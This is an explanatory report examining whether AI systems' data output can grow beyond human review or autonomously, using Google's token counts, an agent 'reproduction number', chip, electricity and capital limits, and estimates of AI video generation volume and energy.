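# Whether AI systems can expand their own data output, and what limits how much they generate

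## What is being claimed, and how output is measured

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound, video or code when someone gives them an instruction. Companies run these models at very large scale and increasingly connect them to software that lets them work through long tasks unattended. Some people conclude that the volume of machine-made data will keep rising, exceed what humans can oversee, and eventually grow with no humans involved. Whether they are right depends largely on which quantity we count and on what keeps the machines running.

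### Three claims that people run together

The mildest claim is that output keeps growing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says the production of text, images, audio and video is starting to accelerate dramatically. Extrapolations of the world's total data rest on the same claim. So did a 2022 Europol estimate, cited in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet*, that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. To support the claim, someone has to measure the same quantity in the same way at several dates and find it still rising. It would count against the claim if the measurements leveled off, or if the rising quantity turned out to be the text that models take in rather than the text they produce.

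A different claim is that output outgrows what people can review. The relevant measure is the ratio of output to review capacity, which is how much people, and the tools they trust, can check in a given time. Output can double every year without outgrowing capacity if capacity doubles too, while constant output can exceed capacity if the number of reviewers falls. Longer review queues, or a rising share of work released unchecked, would be evidence that output has exceeded capacity. Stable queues would be evidence against this, provided that reviewers have not started checking less carefully.

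The strongest claim is autonomous expansion, meaning that output keeps growing without further human instructions or human money. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) models a version of this, in which AI-driven knowledge production drives further production until energy, heat and the density of data storage slow it down. The alarm over Moltbook, a forum where AI agents post to one another, drew on a similar idea. In principle, the test is to stop the instructions and payments and see whether output keeps growing. Volume alone is not evidence either way, because people can order as much output as they can pay for.

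Suppose a retailer buys ten times as many machine-written product descriptions as it did last year. The retailer's editors may well have lost track of the output, but its growth is not autonomous, because the retailer can stop paying at any time.

### Tokens, inference, agents and synthetic data

A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's help page *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the rule of thumb that one token is about four characters, or three quarters of a word, in English.

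Inference means running a trained model to produce output. A single run uses very little energy compared with training. *Limits to AI Growth* (2025), a review of the obstacles to ever larger AI systems, cites an estimate that BLOOMz-7B, a small open language model, would have to run about 590 million times before inference had used as much energy as training. A service with 100 million users would reach that number after six requests from each user.

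An AI agent is a model that runs in a loop and acts through software tools, with no person approving each step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers usually build one by giving a model a memory, a computer interface and a web browser, and writing code (the "scaffolding") to connect them. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that agents may delegate tasks to other agents. Delegation matters for autonomous expansion because one agent's output can become another agent's instruction.

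Synthetic data is training data that a model produced. According to *The End of AI Exponentiation* (2026), it helps with simulation and specialized reasoning tasks, but relying on it heavily may reduce the diversity of models and reinforce their errors. Training on synthetic data creates a loop in which output becomes input, but a developer still chooses the data and pays for the training run.

### Five stages of one output

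When a programmer asks a coding agent to repair a failing test, the agent's work passes through up to five stages. The volume changes so much between stages that measuring it at one isn't enough to work out the volume at another.

At the first stage the model *processes* text. Processed tokens include input, hidden reasoning and output. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. At the median, a model call took in about 119,000 tokens of earlier history and 875 new tokens, and produced 214 tokens, or about 160 words. Across all sessions, the models took in 54.90 billion tokens and produced 186.9 million, a ratio of 294 to 1. The developers came from the researchers' own circle, so the ratio describes one kind of heavy professional use, not AI use in general.

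The imbalance arises because a language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent software sends the entire history again each time. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) points out that total input therefore grows with the square of the number of turns. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, a session of *n* turns takes in 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens, or 55,000 after ten turns and 210,000 after twenty. Most of this is repetition. In Zhu and colleagues' record, 52.56 billion of the input tokens were old history that the provider had cached, and providers charge roughly a tenth of the normal price for reading such tokens.

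*Generated* output is only what the model produces. Its share of the processed total depends heavily on the kind of work. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. It found that the average request had grown to over 6,000 input tokens and about 400 output tokens, or 15 to 1. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports 15.31 billion input tokens and 20.2 million output tokens for a company's coding agents, or 758 to 1. A trillion processed tokens might therefore include about 60 billion generated tokens at the first ratio, but little more than one billion at the second.

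Much of what a model generates never reaches the third stage, where someone *publishes* it (puts it where other people can find it). The programmer with the failing test, for example, may publish only three changed lines. OpenAI notes that output tokens can include internal reasoning that does not appear in the answer. For Codex, Zhu and colleagues could count this reasoning separately, and it made up 41% of the output. Agents also overwrite their own work. In the company case, Claude Opus generated four times as many output tokens as GLM, a model that ran on local machines, for a comparable volume of code. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* attributes the difference to long reasoning and repeated rewrites of whole files.

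Data that someone keeps is *stored*, and a system's data footprint is all the data it has produced that still exists. Unlike a rate of production, the footprint can grow while production falls, as long as nobody deletes anything, and it can shrink while production rises if operators delete enough old files. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *To Store or To Regenerate?*, examined almost three years of requests on a large image-generation platform. They calculated that keeping all 92.3 million images on hard disks would cost about $5,800 over that period, compared with $2.11 million for regenerating each image whenever someone requested it. At these prices an operator has little reason to delete images, so a large store of them is weak evidence that anyone wants them.

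In the last stage, someone *reads*, watches or hears the output. On the same platform, the most popular 1% of images drew 38% of the requests, and the top 10% drew 71%. That works out to an average of about 850 requests for an image in the top 1% and about seven for one in the bottom 90%. The average for the bottom 90% is too high if some images were never requested, because those images wouldn't appear in a record of requests. A similar gap appears on the web. Axios reports that the marketing firm Graphite classed about half of new articles as AI-generated, but only 14% of the articles that ranked in Google Search.

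### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists use the reproduction number for the average number of people that one infected person infects. For AI output it is the average number of further outputs that one output triggers without a person's prompt. Call it *R*. One prompted output leads to *R* outputs in the next round, *R*² in the round after that, and so on. When *R* is below 1 the rounds shrink, and the total, with the original included, comes to

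1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

At *R* = 0.8, the total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 outputs. One comes from a person, four follow from it, and then the process ends. At *R* = 1.2, there is no finite total. The tenth round after the first output is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times its size, and the fiftieth is about 9,100 times its size. No real process can grow like this for long, because some resource runs out and *R* falls to 1 or below.

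If the number of follow-ups varies randomly around an average of 1.2 (with a Poisson distribution, in the standard model), about 69% of the chains that start from a single output still die out by chance.

Zhu and colleagues found that a coding agent made 8.8 model calls on average to complete one request before returning control to the user. If each call counts as one output, then 1/(1 − *R*) = 8.8 and *R* is about 0.89. Half of the requests needed at most one call beyond the user's own, while the top 1% needed 86 or more. The process is still designed to end when the agent gives its final answer.

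At an *R* of 0.89, every chain still begins with a person and ends by itself. The number of human prompts stops mattering only when *R* is above 1. Below that threshold, raising *R* from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the output per prompt from 5 to 10, and 0.95 gives 20. Agents that work longer on each request can therefore multiply output many times over while *R* stays below 1.

A steady stream of output does not show that *R* is above 1. If a program posts every hour because its owner set a timer, each post is triggered by the timer rather than by the previous post, so there is no reproduction. Even an *R* above 1 does not establish autonomous expansion as defined above, because *R* counts prompts without accounting for who pays. A group of agents that keep prompting one another could have an *R* above 1 while a person pays for every token.

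### What can stop the growth

*Limits to AI Growth* uses a diagram from system dynamics, the method behind the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*. In the diagram, a reinforcing loop drives growth until the process nears the capacity of its surroundings, and then growth slows. The barriers in the review mostly concern building larger models, and not all of them apply to output. For example, a model can keep writing even if a shortage of fresh training data stops it from improving. There are eight candidate limits on output.

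| Limit | What it restricts | Sign that it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much all users together can generate | Providers ration or delay requests |
| Electricity | How many chips can run | New hardware waits for a grid connection |
| Memory and network bandwidth | How fast data reach the processor and the user | Processors stand idle while data arrive |
| Storage | The data footprint | Operators delete files or refuse new ones |
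| Money | Anything that someone has to pay for | Customers cut their use when budgets run out |
| Audience | What people read, watch or hear | New items draw hardly any requests |
| Platform rules | What a site publishes or promotes | The site blocks, removes or demotes items |
| Review capacity | What people accept after a check | Queues lengthen |

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) calls energy the most immediate constraint and often the most limiting one, because the grid connection can fix the size of a data centre before any chips are installed. Google's chief executive said in May that many companies had already exceeded their token budgets for the year (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*), which suggests that money can also be a limit, though he was presenting a cheaper model at the time. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) considers a much more distant limit, the amount of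 waste heat a planet can shed. That limit is physically real, but it cannot explain why output stops at a particular level this year.

The scarcest resource determines the volume of output. Suppose a publisher has enough chips to generate 1,000 articles a day, enough electricity for 800, enough money for 500, and enough editors to check 50. If it publishes only checked articles, it publishes 50 a day. Doubling the chips or making electricity free would not change that. Doubling the editors would raise output to 100, and with further hiring, money would become the limit at 500. Even large growth in one resource is therefore poor evidence about output unless we know that resource was the scarcest.

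Unlike chips or electricity, review capacity limits output only where someone enforces it. If the publisher dropped its rule about checking, output would jump at once from 50 to 500 articles a day, and 450 of them would go out with no human check.

Four questions therefore apply to any case of growing AI output. How much output is there, and at which of the five stages was it counted? Is it caused by a person's prompt, a standing order such as a timer, or earlier output? Which limit does it reach first? Can people still oversee the result, and if so, how?

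## Google's token count and the electricity and chips behind it

Most AI companies disclose little about how much their models process. Google has announced a monthly token total several times since 2024, so we can check whether one measure of AI activity keeps growing, and how many chips and how much electricity that growth requires.

### Two years of growth

In May 2026 Pichai put Google's total at over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month (3.2 × 10¹⁵), up from roughly 480 trillion a year earlier and 9.7 trillion a year before that. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* gives figures for June and October 2025.

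| Month | Tokens processed per month | Factor since the previous figure | Average growth per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 9.7 trillion | | |
| May 2025 | 480 trillion | 49 | 38% |
| June 2025 | 980 trillion | 2.0 | 104% |
| October 2025 | 1,300 trillion | 1.3 | 7% |
| May 2026 | 3,200 trillion | 2.5 | 14% |

The count grew about 49-fold in the first year and about sevenfold in the second. The sevenfold figure overstates recent growth, because the count doubled between May and June 2025 and then rose by a factor of 3.3 over the next eleven months. The Decoder pointed out in October 2025 that growth had slowed since June. Growth later picked up, but not to the first year's pace.

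A narrower series, which runs to October 2026, covers Google's model APIs, the interfaces through which other companies' software sends requests to Google's models. The APIs handled 7 billion tokens a minute in October 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Sundar Pichai hails Google-parent Alphabet's first $100 billion quarter* (2025). In July 2026 the rate was about 22 billion, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. By October it had reached nearly 32 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. That is 4.6 times the rate a year earlier and amounts to about 1.4 quadrillion tokens a month through the APIs alone, more than Google processed in all its products a year earlier.

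In May the APIs processed 19 billion tokens a minute, or about 830 trillion a month. If the company-wide total includes them, they made up roughly a quarter of it. Google's own programmers used more than three trillion tokens a day in their AI tools, six times as many as in March and about 3% of the total. Most of the rest presumably came from consumer products such as the Gemini app and Search, where more than 2.5 billion people a month see AI-written summaries above their results.

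People start most of this activity, directly or indirectly, but not always by asking a model for something. Someone who types a search query may get a summary without requesting one. Google also announced agents that run around the clock on its servers and watch for information a user has said they want, so they are standing orders in the sense used above. The published total combines all of these, so we can't use it to work out the reproduction number or whether it is rising.

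### How much of the count is output

Pichai describes tokens as the units of data that Google's models process, so the count covers all processed tokens, and Google does not publish what share of them is output. Ratios of input to output from other services give a wide range of estimates. Google's models would have generated about 200 trillion tokens in May 2026 if their ratio matched the 15 to 1 that Aubakirova and colleagues found on OpenRouter, but only about 4 trillion if it matched the 758 to 1 at the company that ran coding agents.

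Google's mix of work probably resembles neither. A search summary needs a lot of input, because the model reads several web pages to write a paragraph. Reasoning models, by contrast, raise the share of output, because their long hidden reasoning counts toward it. The Decoder cites an analysis in which Gemini 2.5 Flash, a reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens per request as its predecessor, and concludes that Google's token total mostly reflects computing effort rather than use.

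That was a reasonable reading of the 2025 figures, but it fits the following year less well. Pichai also reported that daily requests in the Gemini app had grown more than sevenfold in the year to May 2026, about as fast as the total token count. In that app, at least, longer hidden reasoning need not have been the main cause of growth in tokens. Google hasn't published the app's token count, so we can't tell how much its tokens per request changed.

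The upper estimate of output, 200 trillion tokens a month, works out to only about 620 words per person per day across eight billion people. That takes less than three minutes to read.

The total takes up little storage. A token of English text is about four bytes, so 3.2 quadrillion tokens come to about 13 petabytes (13 million gigabytes), which would fit on about 430 hard drives of 30 terabytes each. The generated part would fit on 27 of those drives at a ratio of 15 to 1, and on a single drive at 758 to 1. This estimate is rough because many other scripts need more bytes per character, and tokens that represent pieces of images or sound have no fixed file size. But the error would have to be enormous for storage to seriously constrain text, and the main expense is the computation that produces it.

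### How a chip generates text

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to run the text so far through the model's weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that result from training. The weights are too large to stay inside the processor. They sit in memory beside it, and the processor has to fetch them again at every step. The memory's bandwidth, meaning the amount of data it can deliver per second, therefore sets a ceiling:

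steps per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights.

A "dense" model uses all its weights for every token. If it has 50 billion parameters stored at one byte each, the chip has to read 50 gigabytes from memory at each step. With memory that delivers 8 terabytes a second, that takes 6.25 thousandths of a second, so the chip can take at most 160 steps a second. A faster processor wouldn't help, because it would only spend longer waiting for data.

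The chip in the example reads 400 billion bits to produce one token, which carries very little information. Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) calculate in *Photons = Tokens* that a token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 16.6 bits.

Operators get more tokens from each reading of the weights by batching, which means serving many requests together. The chip reads the weights once and uses them to add one token to every request in the batch. With 100 requests, the maximum output rises from 160 tokens a second to 16,000, although no single user gets more than 160.

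One limit on batching is how fast the chip can do arithmetic. A dense model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the example model needs 100 billion operations per token. If the chip can perform 4 quadrillion operations a second, it can't generate more than 40,000 tokens a second, and it would reach that limit with about 250 requests in the batch.

Memory usually becomes a problem sooner. For each request, the chip stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a key-value cache, which it must also read at each step. Suppose the cache takes one gigabyte per request.

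| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Steps per second | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 GB | 157 | 157 |
| 50 | 100 GB | 80 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 150 GB | 53 | 5,300 |
| 200 | 250 GB | 32 | 6,400 |

Going from 100 requests to 200 raises the chip's total output by only about a fifth, and each user's text arrives 40% more slowly. Total output can't exceed 8,000 tokens a second at any batch size, because near that rate the chip uses almost all its bandwidth on the caches. The caches also have to fit in memory. Coding agents have long histories and therefore large caches, so a chip can serve fewer of them at once.

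Processing an input token takes less chip time than generating an output token. The chip already has the whole prompt, so it can process thousands of input tokens in one pass and read the model's weights once for all of them. Its speed is then limited by arithmetic rather than memory bandwidth. A token count made up mostly of input can therefore grow much faster than the same hardware could generate output.

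Storing each weight in fewer bits also raises the ceiling. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the example model shrinks from 100 gigabytes to 25, and the chip goes from 80 steps a second to 320. Each step also uses a quarter as much energy to move weights. These gains hold only if the less precise weights don't spoil the answers, and operators can't repeat them for long, because two more halvings would bring each weight down to a single bit.

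### The energy in a token

The physicist David MacKay analyzed energy policy by putting every source and every use into the same unit and checking whether the numbers balanced. Litowitz and colleagues set out to do the same for AI. They use the token as their unit and start with the least energy a token could require.

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

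*E* = *k* *T* ln 2,

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Litowitz and colleagues count 12 bits per token, which gives a floor of 3.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules.

The paper uses measurements of actual energy use that range from 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on the size of the model. It adopts a value of 0.0005 watt-hours, or 1.8 joules, which is about 5 × 10¹⁹ times the theoretical minimum. The paper concludes from this gap that enormous gains in efficiency are thermodynamically possible.

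The gap is a poor guide to what engineers can achieve, because the floor covers only the bits in the finished token and leaves out the work of choosing it. By the paper's figures, generating a token takes around 10¹² arithmetic operations, and a modern logic gate uses between a thousand and a million times the Landauer minimum each time it switches. Even with perfect gates and all other losses reduced in proportion, a token would still use at least 5 × 10¹³ times the floor. Most of the gap therefore comes from the amount of computation, and reducing that means finding smaller models that answer equally well, which may not exist.

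The figure of 1.8 joules per token, or 0.0005 watt-hours, matters more because it can be used to convert electricity into tokens. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit on a household bill, and at this rate it yields 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens. In their balance sheet, Litowitz and colleagues apply the rate to American electricity and divide the result by the world's population.

| | 2024 | 2028 (projected) |
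|---|---|---|
| Electricity used by AI in the US | 65 TWh | 326 TWh |
| Share of US electricity generation | 1.6% | 7.2% |
| Tokens per year at 1.8 joules each | 1.3 × 10¹⁷ | 6.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| The same, per person per day | 44,500 | 225,000 |
| Estimated demand per person per day | 125 | |

The 2028 figure of 225,000 tokens a day for each person on Earth is about 169,000 words, which Litowitz and colleagues compare to a novel. The calculation uses the top of a projected electricity range that starts at 165 TWh, and it assumes that efficiency stays at its 2024 level and that all the electricity goes to inference. Litowitz and colleagues estimate that training takes 30 to 40% of the electricity, which would lower the figure to about 150,000 tokens.

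The 2024 column has a more serious problem. Litowitz and colleagues infer from a demand of 125 tokens and a capacity of 44,500 that a shortage of installed hardware, rather than of energy, was holding output back. But AI hardware actually consumed the 65 TWh in 2024, so that electricity wasn't sitting unused while companies waited for chips. At 1.8 joules per token, the estimated demand of a trillion tokens a day would have needed only about 0.18 TWh over the year, less than 0.3% of what the hardware used. Training can't explain a gap that large. Either people used far more tokens than the estimate allows, or each token took far more energy on average once idle machines and other kinds of AI work are included, or both. Because the figures don't fit together, we can't infer from them which resource was scarce.

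### Checking the estimate against Google's electricity bill

The demand estimate of a trillion tokens a day worldwide also dates from mid-2024, when it was at least compatible with Google's count of about a third of a trillion a day. By May 2026, Google alone was processing 105 trillion a day, about 13,000 for every person on Earth.

At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, processing tokens at Google's May 2026 rate would use about 19 TWh of electricity a year. Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report*, which covers the environmental figures of Google's parent company Alphabet, gives 42.4 TWh for all the company's data centres in 2025. The estimate is therefore possible, but it would mean that language models used a large share of the electricity in data centres that also run search, video, email and cloud services.

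The token count is from 2026, but the electricity figure is from 2025. If Google had processed October's 1.3 quadrillion tokens in every month of 2025, the same rate per token would give 7.8 TWh, or a more plausible 18% of the electricity. October's count is probably too high for the year as a whole.

The estimate of 19 TWh a year is probably still too high, because the 1.8 joules are for an output token and most of Google's tokens are likely to be input. If one token in sixteen were output, as on OpenRouter, and an input token took a tenth of the energy, the May 2026 count would need about 3 TWh a year. Nobody outside Google can say whether a tenth is right, and the true figure for a mixture of small search models and large reasoning models could be well above or below it. The average can't be as high as 0.002 watt-hours per processed token, the top of the measured range, because Google's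 models would then need 77 TWh a year, nearly twice what all its data centres used in 2025.

Google's own estimate suggests that 1.8 joules (0.0005 watt-hours) per output token is roughly right for ordinary chat. The Decoder reports that Google puts the electricity for a typical text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours. At 0.0005 watt-hours per token, that would cover 480 tokens, or about 360 words, which is a plausible length for a chatbot's answer. Google notes that nobody has independently verified its per-prompt figures and that they will change with its models and with how people use them. The Decoder objects that a typical text prompt leaves out heavier work, such as analysing documents, making images or running agents. Both points limit how far anyone can generalize from the figure.

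### More power or more tokens per joule

The number of tokens Google processes in a year is the electricity it uses on them multiplied by the number of tokens it gets from each unit of electricity. Google can increase the total by using more electricity, which requires power stations and grid connections, or by getting more tokens from each unit, which requires better chips, smaller models, larger batches or more repeated input that it has already cached.

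Google's data centres used 30.8 TWh in 2024, according to TechRadar's *Google's data centers using more power than ever before*. Their use rose about 38% to 42.4 TWh in 2025. The token count grew by a factor of 6.7 between May 2025 and May 2026. Dividing 6.7 by 1.38 gives 4.8, which looks like the gain in efficiency.

The efficiency gain may be much smaller. The division assumes that language models took the same share of the electricity in both years, and Google doesn't publish that share. If it had risen from 10% to 30%, the electricity for language models would have grown fourfold, from about 3 TWh to nearly 13 TWh, leaving only a factor of 1.6 for efficiency. The measured periods also overlap only partly. And a shift towards input tokens, which take less electricity to process, would look like an efficiency gain even if the electricity needed to generate each output token had not changed.

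Electricity use by data centres as a whole is growing far more slowly than the number of tokens. The International Energy Agency expects data centres worldwide to use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2025, or about 15% more each year. A token count that grew sevenfold every year would be almost 17,000 times as high after five years. With twice the electricity, each joule would have to yield about 8,400 times as many tokens, which is a sixfold improvement every year.

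Google could do better than the average for a while. Its data centres grew by 38% in 2025, compared with the average of 15%, and it can move electricity from other work to language models until they use most of the power. New chips also help, but Pichai says Google's latest inference chip, the TPU 8i, delivers at most twice the performance per watt of its predecessor. Software would have to supply the remaining factor of three every year.

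Most of the known efficiency improvements, like storing weights in fewer bits, can happen only a few times, so a sevenfold annual rise that lasts until 2030 is very unlikely. The slower growth on Google's APIs may be an early sign of this. The Landauer limit would not prevent such a rise, because a token that used 8,400 times less energy than 1.8 joules would still use more than 10¹⁵ times the theoretical minimum.

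Litowitz and colleagues stress that their projected 2028 capacity is more than a thousand times the demand of mid-2024. By May 2026, Google's count alone had reduced that margin to a factor of 17. If the count grew sevenfold a year and each token still took 1.8 joules, Google would need all 326 TWh before the end of 2027, much earlier than with efficiency gains.

### Chips, grid connections and capital

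Google's statements suggest that it could already sell more than it can produce. Pichai told investors in July 2026 that the company was still "supply constrained", which he called a sign of momentum. Executives have an interest in blaming slower sales on a shortage rather than a lack of buyers, but the company's behaviour supports him. CNA's *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* reports that Alphabet's finance chief expects lower profit margins because the company is renting computing capacity from other providers. It would have no reason to rent capacity if its own chips were idle.

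The shortage can't end quickly. Pichai said that Google's present capacity reflects decisions from 2024 and that finding extra capacity for customers in 2027 would be "incredibly difficult", according to Outlook India's *Google Cloud Is "Forgoing" Revenue For AI Research, Says Sundar Pichai*. In the spring of 2024, Google was processing under 10 trillion tokens a month, and anyone ordering equipment had to plan for a load that would grow 330-fold in two years. Factories that make advanced chips take even longer, at three to five years, and cost more than $20 billion each, according to Litowitz and colleagues.

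When computing capacity is short, managers at Google decide who gets it. Outlook India reports that the company reserves computing power for its research division, Google DeepMind, even when that means turning away revenue from cloud customers. The volume of tokens that customers can buy therefore depends on a choice that Google's managers make and could reverse.

The wait for a grid connection matters more than the price of electricity, because a finished data centre can't produce anything until it is connected. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the US industrial price that Litowitz and colleagues use, the 42.4 TWh would cost about $3 billion. Doubling that price would add another $3 billion, which is small next to the $195 billion to $205 billion that Alphabet expects to invest in 2026.

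To avoid this, Google bought the data-centre and energy development business of Intersect Power for $4.75 billion in cash and assumed debt. According to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026), the purchase lets Google build data centres next to their own power plants and so bypass the grid and its delays. New power plants face the same queues. In *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report*, Brandt (2026), Google's chief sustainability officer, lists long waits for a grid connection among the things that slow new carbon-free generation. She says 2025 brought the largest increase in electricity demand in the company's history.

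A power limit also changes which chips are worth buying. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued that a rival's chips would be too expensive even if they were free. His reasoning, as Litowitz and colleagues explain it, is that if a site can draw only a fixed amount of power, chips that produce half as many tokens per watt halve what the site can sell. Huang is promoting his own product, but the arithmetic holds wherever power is the scarce resource. An operator who can't get a larger power connection can therefore still raise output by replacing old chips with ones that produce more tokens per watt.

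Litowitz and colleagues add copper to the list of possible shortages. Data centres used about 500,000 tons of it in 2024 and are forecast to use 1.1 million tons a year by 2030. A new mine takes 15 to 20 years to open, while a new generation of AI chips arrives about every two years. Copper is still unlikely to be the binding limit, because 1.1 million tons would be only about 4% of world demand. In a shortage, prices would rise, but companies that spend hundreds of billions on data centres could outbid most other buyers.

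Money limits Google less than hardware does, but that limit is getting tighter. Google spent $31 billion on capital investment in 2022 and expects to spend more than six times as much in 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet invested $51.4 billion, while its operations brought in $42.3 billion. Its free cash flow was therefore negative $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row after 22 years as a listed company without one. A European fine of $5.2 billion made the quarter look worse. Alphabet still held $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of the quarter, and IBTimes UK reports that it raised another $28.7 billion by issuing debt.

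Alphabet could therefore run quarterly deficits of this size for years. It says investment will rise significantly again in 2027, and CNA puts the combined 2026 spending of Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta at well over $700 billion. Investors and customers will determine whether this spending continues. Alphabet's shares fell more than 10% after the October results, although Google Cloud's revenue had more than doubled in a year. If customers began to spend less, Alphabet would have a reason to stop building long before it ran out of cash.

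### Whether efficiency saves electricity

Litowitz and colleagues argue that more efficient chips will increase the electricity used to generate tokens. The economist William Stanley Jevons made the same argument about coal in 1865. James Watt's steam engine needed less coal for the same work, which made steam power worthwhile in industries that had never used it, and England's coal consumption rose sharply.

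How greater efficiency affects total electricity use depends on how strongly demand responds. If the energy per token falls to a tenth, total electricity use halves when people use five times as many tokens and doubles when they use twenty times as many. The full Jevons effect, in which total electricity use rises, occurs only when token use grows by a larger factor than efficiency does.

Litowitz and colleagues claim that this happens every time the cost of AI falls tenfold. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released a strong model that was roughly ten times cheaper to run than its competitors. They say demand exploded afterwards, but they don't measure the increase or separate the effect of the lower price from that of better models and new products.

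Google's figures are compatible with the argument, since its token count and electricity use both rose, but they don't prove it. People who see AI summaries in Search pay nothing per token, so a fall in the cost of tokens can't have changed their behaviour directly. It may have changed Google's behaviour, which would be a Jevons effect that works through the supplier's decisions. Google can afford to put summaries above billions of search results only if each one is cheap, and Pichai reported in July that the cost of a response in AI Mode, the conversational version of Search, had fallen to its lowest level since launch.

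Computing capacity is currently short, so operators have good reason to run their chips at full load. If engineers double the number of tokens a chip can generate, the operator can serve more of the waiting customers while the chip draws about as much power as before. Efficiency gains would start to save electricity only once no customers were waiting and operators could leave some chips idle.

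## AI video and images: the cost of generating, storing and sending them

Images and video take far more computation and bytes than text, so if storage or network capacity limits any kind of AI output, it should limit these.

### How many videos AI services make

No company publishes a worldwide count of AI videos. In *Measured from the feed*, Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) estimated one for services that turn a written prompt into a finished clip. They measured two services directly. OpenAI's Sora had a public feed that listed every public video with its length, resolution and prompt, and their crawler, a program that collects pages automatically, recorded 3.3 million videos there in 54 days between February and April 2026. HeyGen shows a running total on its homepage, which the researchers read about every five minutes for 90 days. For six more services, they converted totals the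 companies had announced into yearly rates.

| Service | Basis | Videos per year |
|---|---|---|
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | Company's count for 30 days, divided by four | 3.8 billion |
| Veo in Flow (Google) | Company's total over five months | 660 million |
| Higgsfield | Company's six-month total for all media, 35% of it taken as video | 560 million |
| MiniMax | Company's total over about 17 months | 430 million |
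| Kling (Kuaishou) | Monthly rate at the end of 2025 | 360 million |
| Vidu (Shengshu) | Company's total since April 2024 | 267 million |
| HeyGen | Homepage counter, private videos included | 111 million |
| Sora (OpenAI) | Crawl of public videos only | 22 million |

The rows add up to about 6.2 billion videos a year. Coignion and colleagues measured only 2% of these themselves. Grok Imagine accounts for 61% of the total, and its figure comes from a single xAI post about the 30 days before 2 February 2026. To allow for missing services, they set the top of their range at 9.5 billion. About one billion of the extra 3.3 billion is a guess for ByteDance, which publishes no count.

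xAI had actually reported 1.245 billion clips in those 30 days. Grok Imagine renders about four versions for each prompt, and the researchers divided by four because they wanted to count finished results. Generated output, as defined earlier, includes the versions that users throw away. By that measure Grok Imagine alone makes about 15 billion clips a year, and the total rises from 6.2 billion to about 17.5 billion.

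The study's central estimate of 7.16 billion AI videos is close to the 7.3 billion videos that people upload to YouTube in a year, but the average AI clip lasts about 6.5 seconds, compared with 615 seconds in a random sample of YouTube uploads. The AI services therefore make about 1% as much footage as people upload to YouTube, or roughly six seconds a year for each person on Earth.

### The electricity behind a clip

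Operators save far less by batching requests for video than for text. Most video models use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps. Each step processes the whole clip at once, so even a single request gives the processor plenty of arithmetic to do each time it reads the model's weights. In measurements that Coignion and colleagues cite, the energy per video varied by only 3.3% between batches of one and batches of four.

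In their model, generating an average clip takes 125 seconds on one data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and uses 24.4 watt-hours of electricity. The figure rises to about 100 watt-hours when it includes chips that stand idle between busy hours, the servers around them, cooling and the training of new models. Generating 7.16 billion videos in 2026 would use 724 gigawatt-hours and require 72,600 GPUs. Google's data centres used almost 60 times as much electricity in 2025.

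Inference uses about two thirds of the electricity, and training uses nearly all the rest. Storage accounts for less than 0.2% of each impact the study measured. Excluding training and storage, a clip uses about 67 watt-hours, as much as 280 text prompts to Google's Gemini app at Google's figure of 0.24 watt-hours each.

### Why electricity grows faster than the number of videos

In the study's reference scenario, the number of videos doubles each year from 2027 to 2029 and grows by 60% in 2030, reaching 12.8 times the 2026 number. Electricity use rises more, 74-fold to 53.6 TWh, because the clips also become longer and sharper.

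A video model divides a clip into small blocks of space and time, and at each step it compares every block with every other. In the formula that Coignion and colleagues use, the number of blocks is

(1 + seconds × frames per second ÷ 4) × (height ÷ 16) × (width ÷ 16),

with height and width in pixels. At 24 frames a second, a five-second clip in 480p resolution has about 49,000 blocks, while a ten-second clip in 720p has about 220,000, or 4.5 times as many. The number of comparisons grows with the square of that, so this part of the work increases about 20-fold for a clip that lasts only twice as long.

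In the reference scenario, longer clips and higher resolution alone would raise the energy per clip 20.9-fold by 2030, but better chips and software hold the increase to 8.8-fold, from 24.4 to 214 watt-hours. The number of clips grows 12.8-fold, so the electricity used for inference rises roughly 110-fold. Total electricity use rises only 74-fold because training starts at a third of the total and grows by 15% a year.

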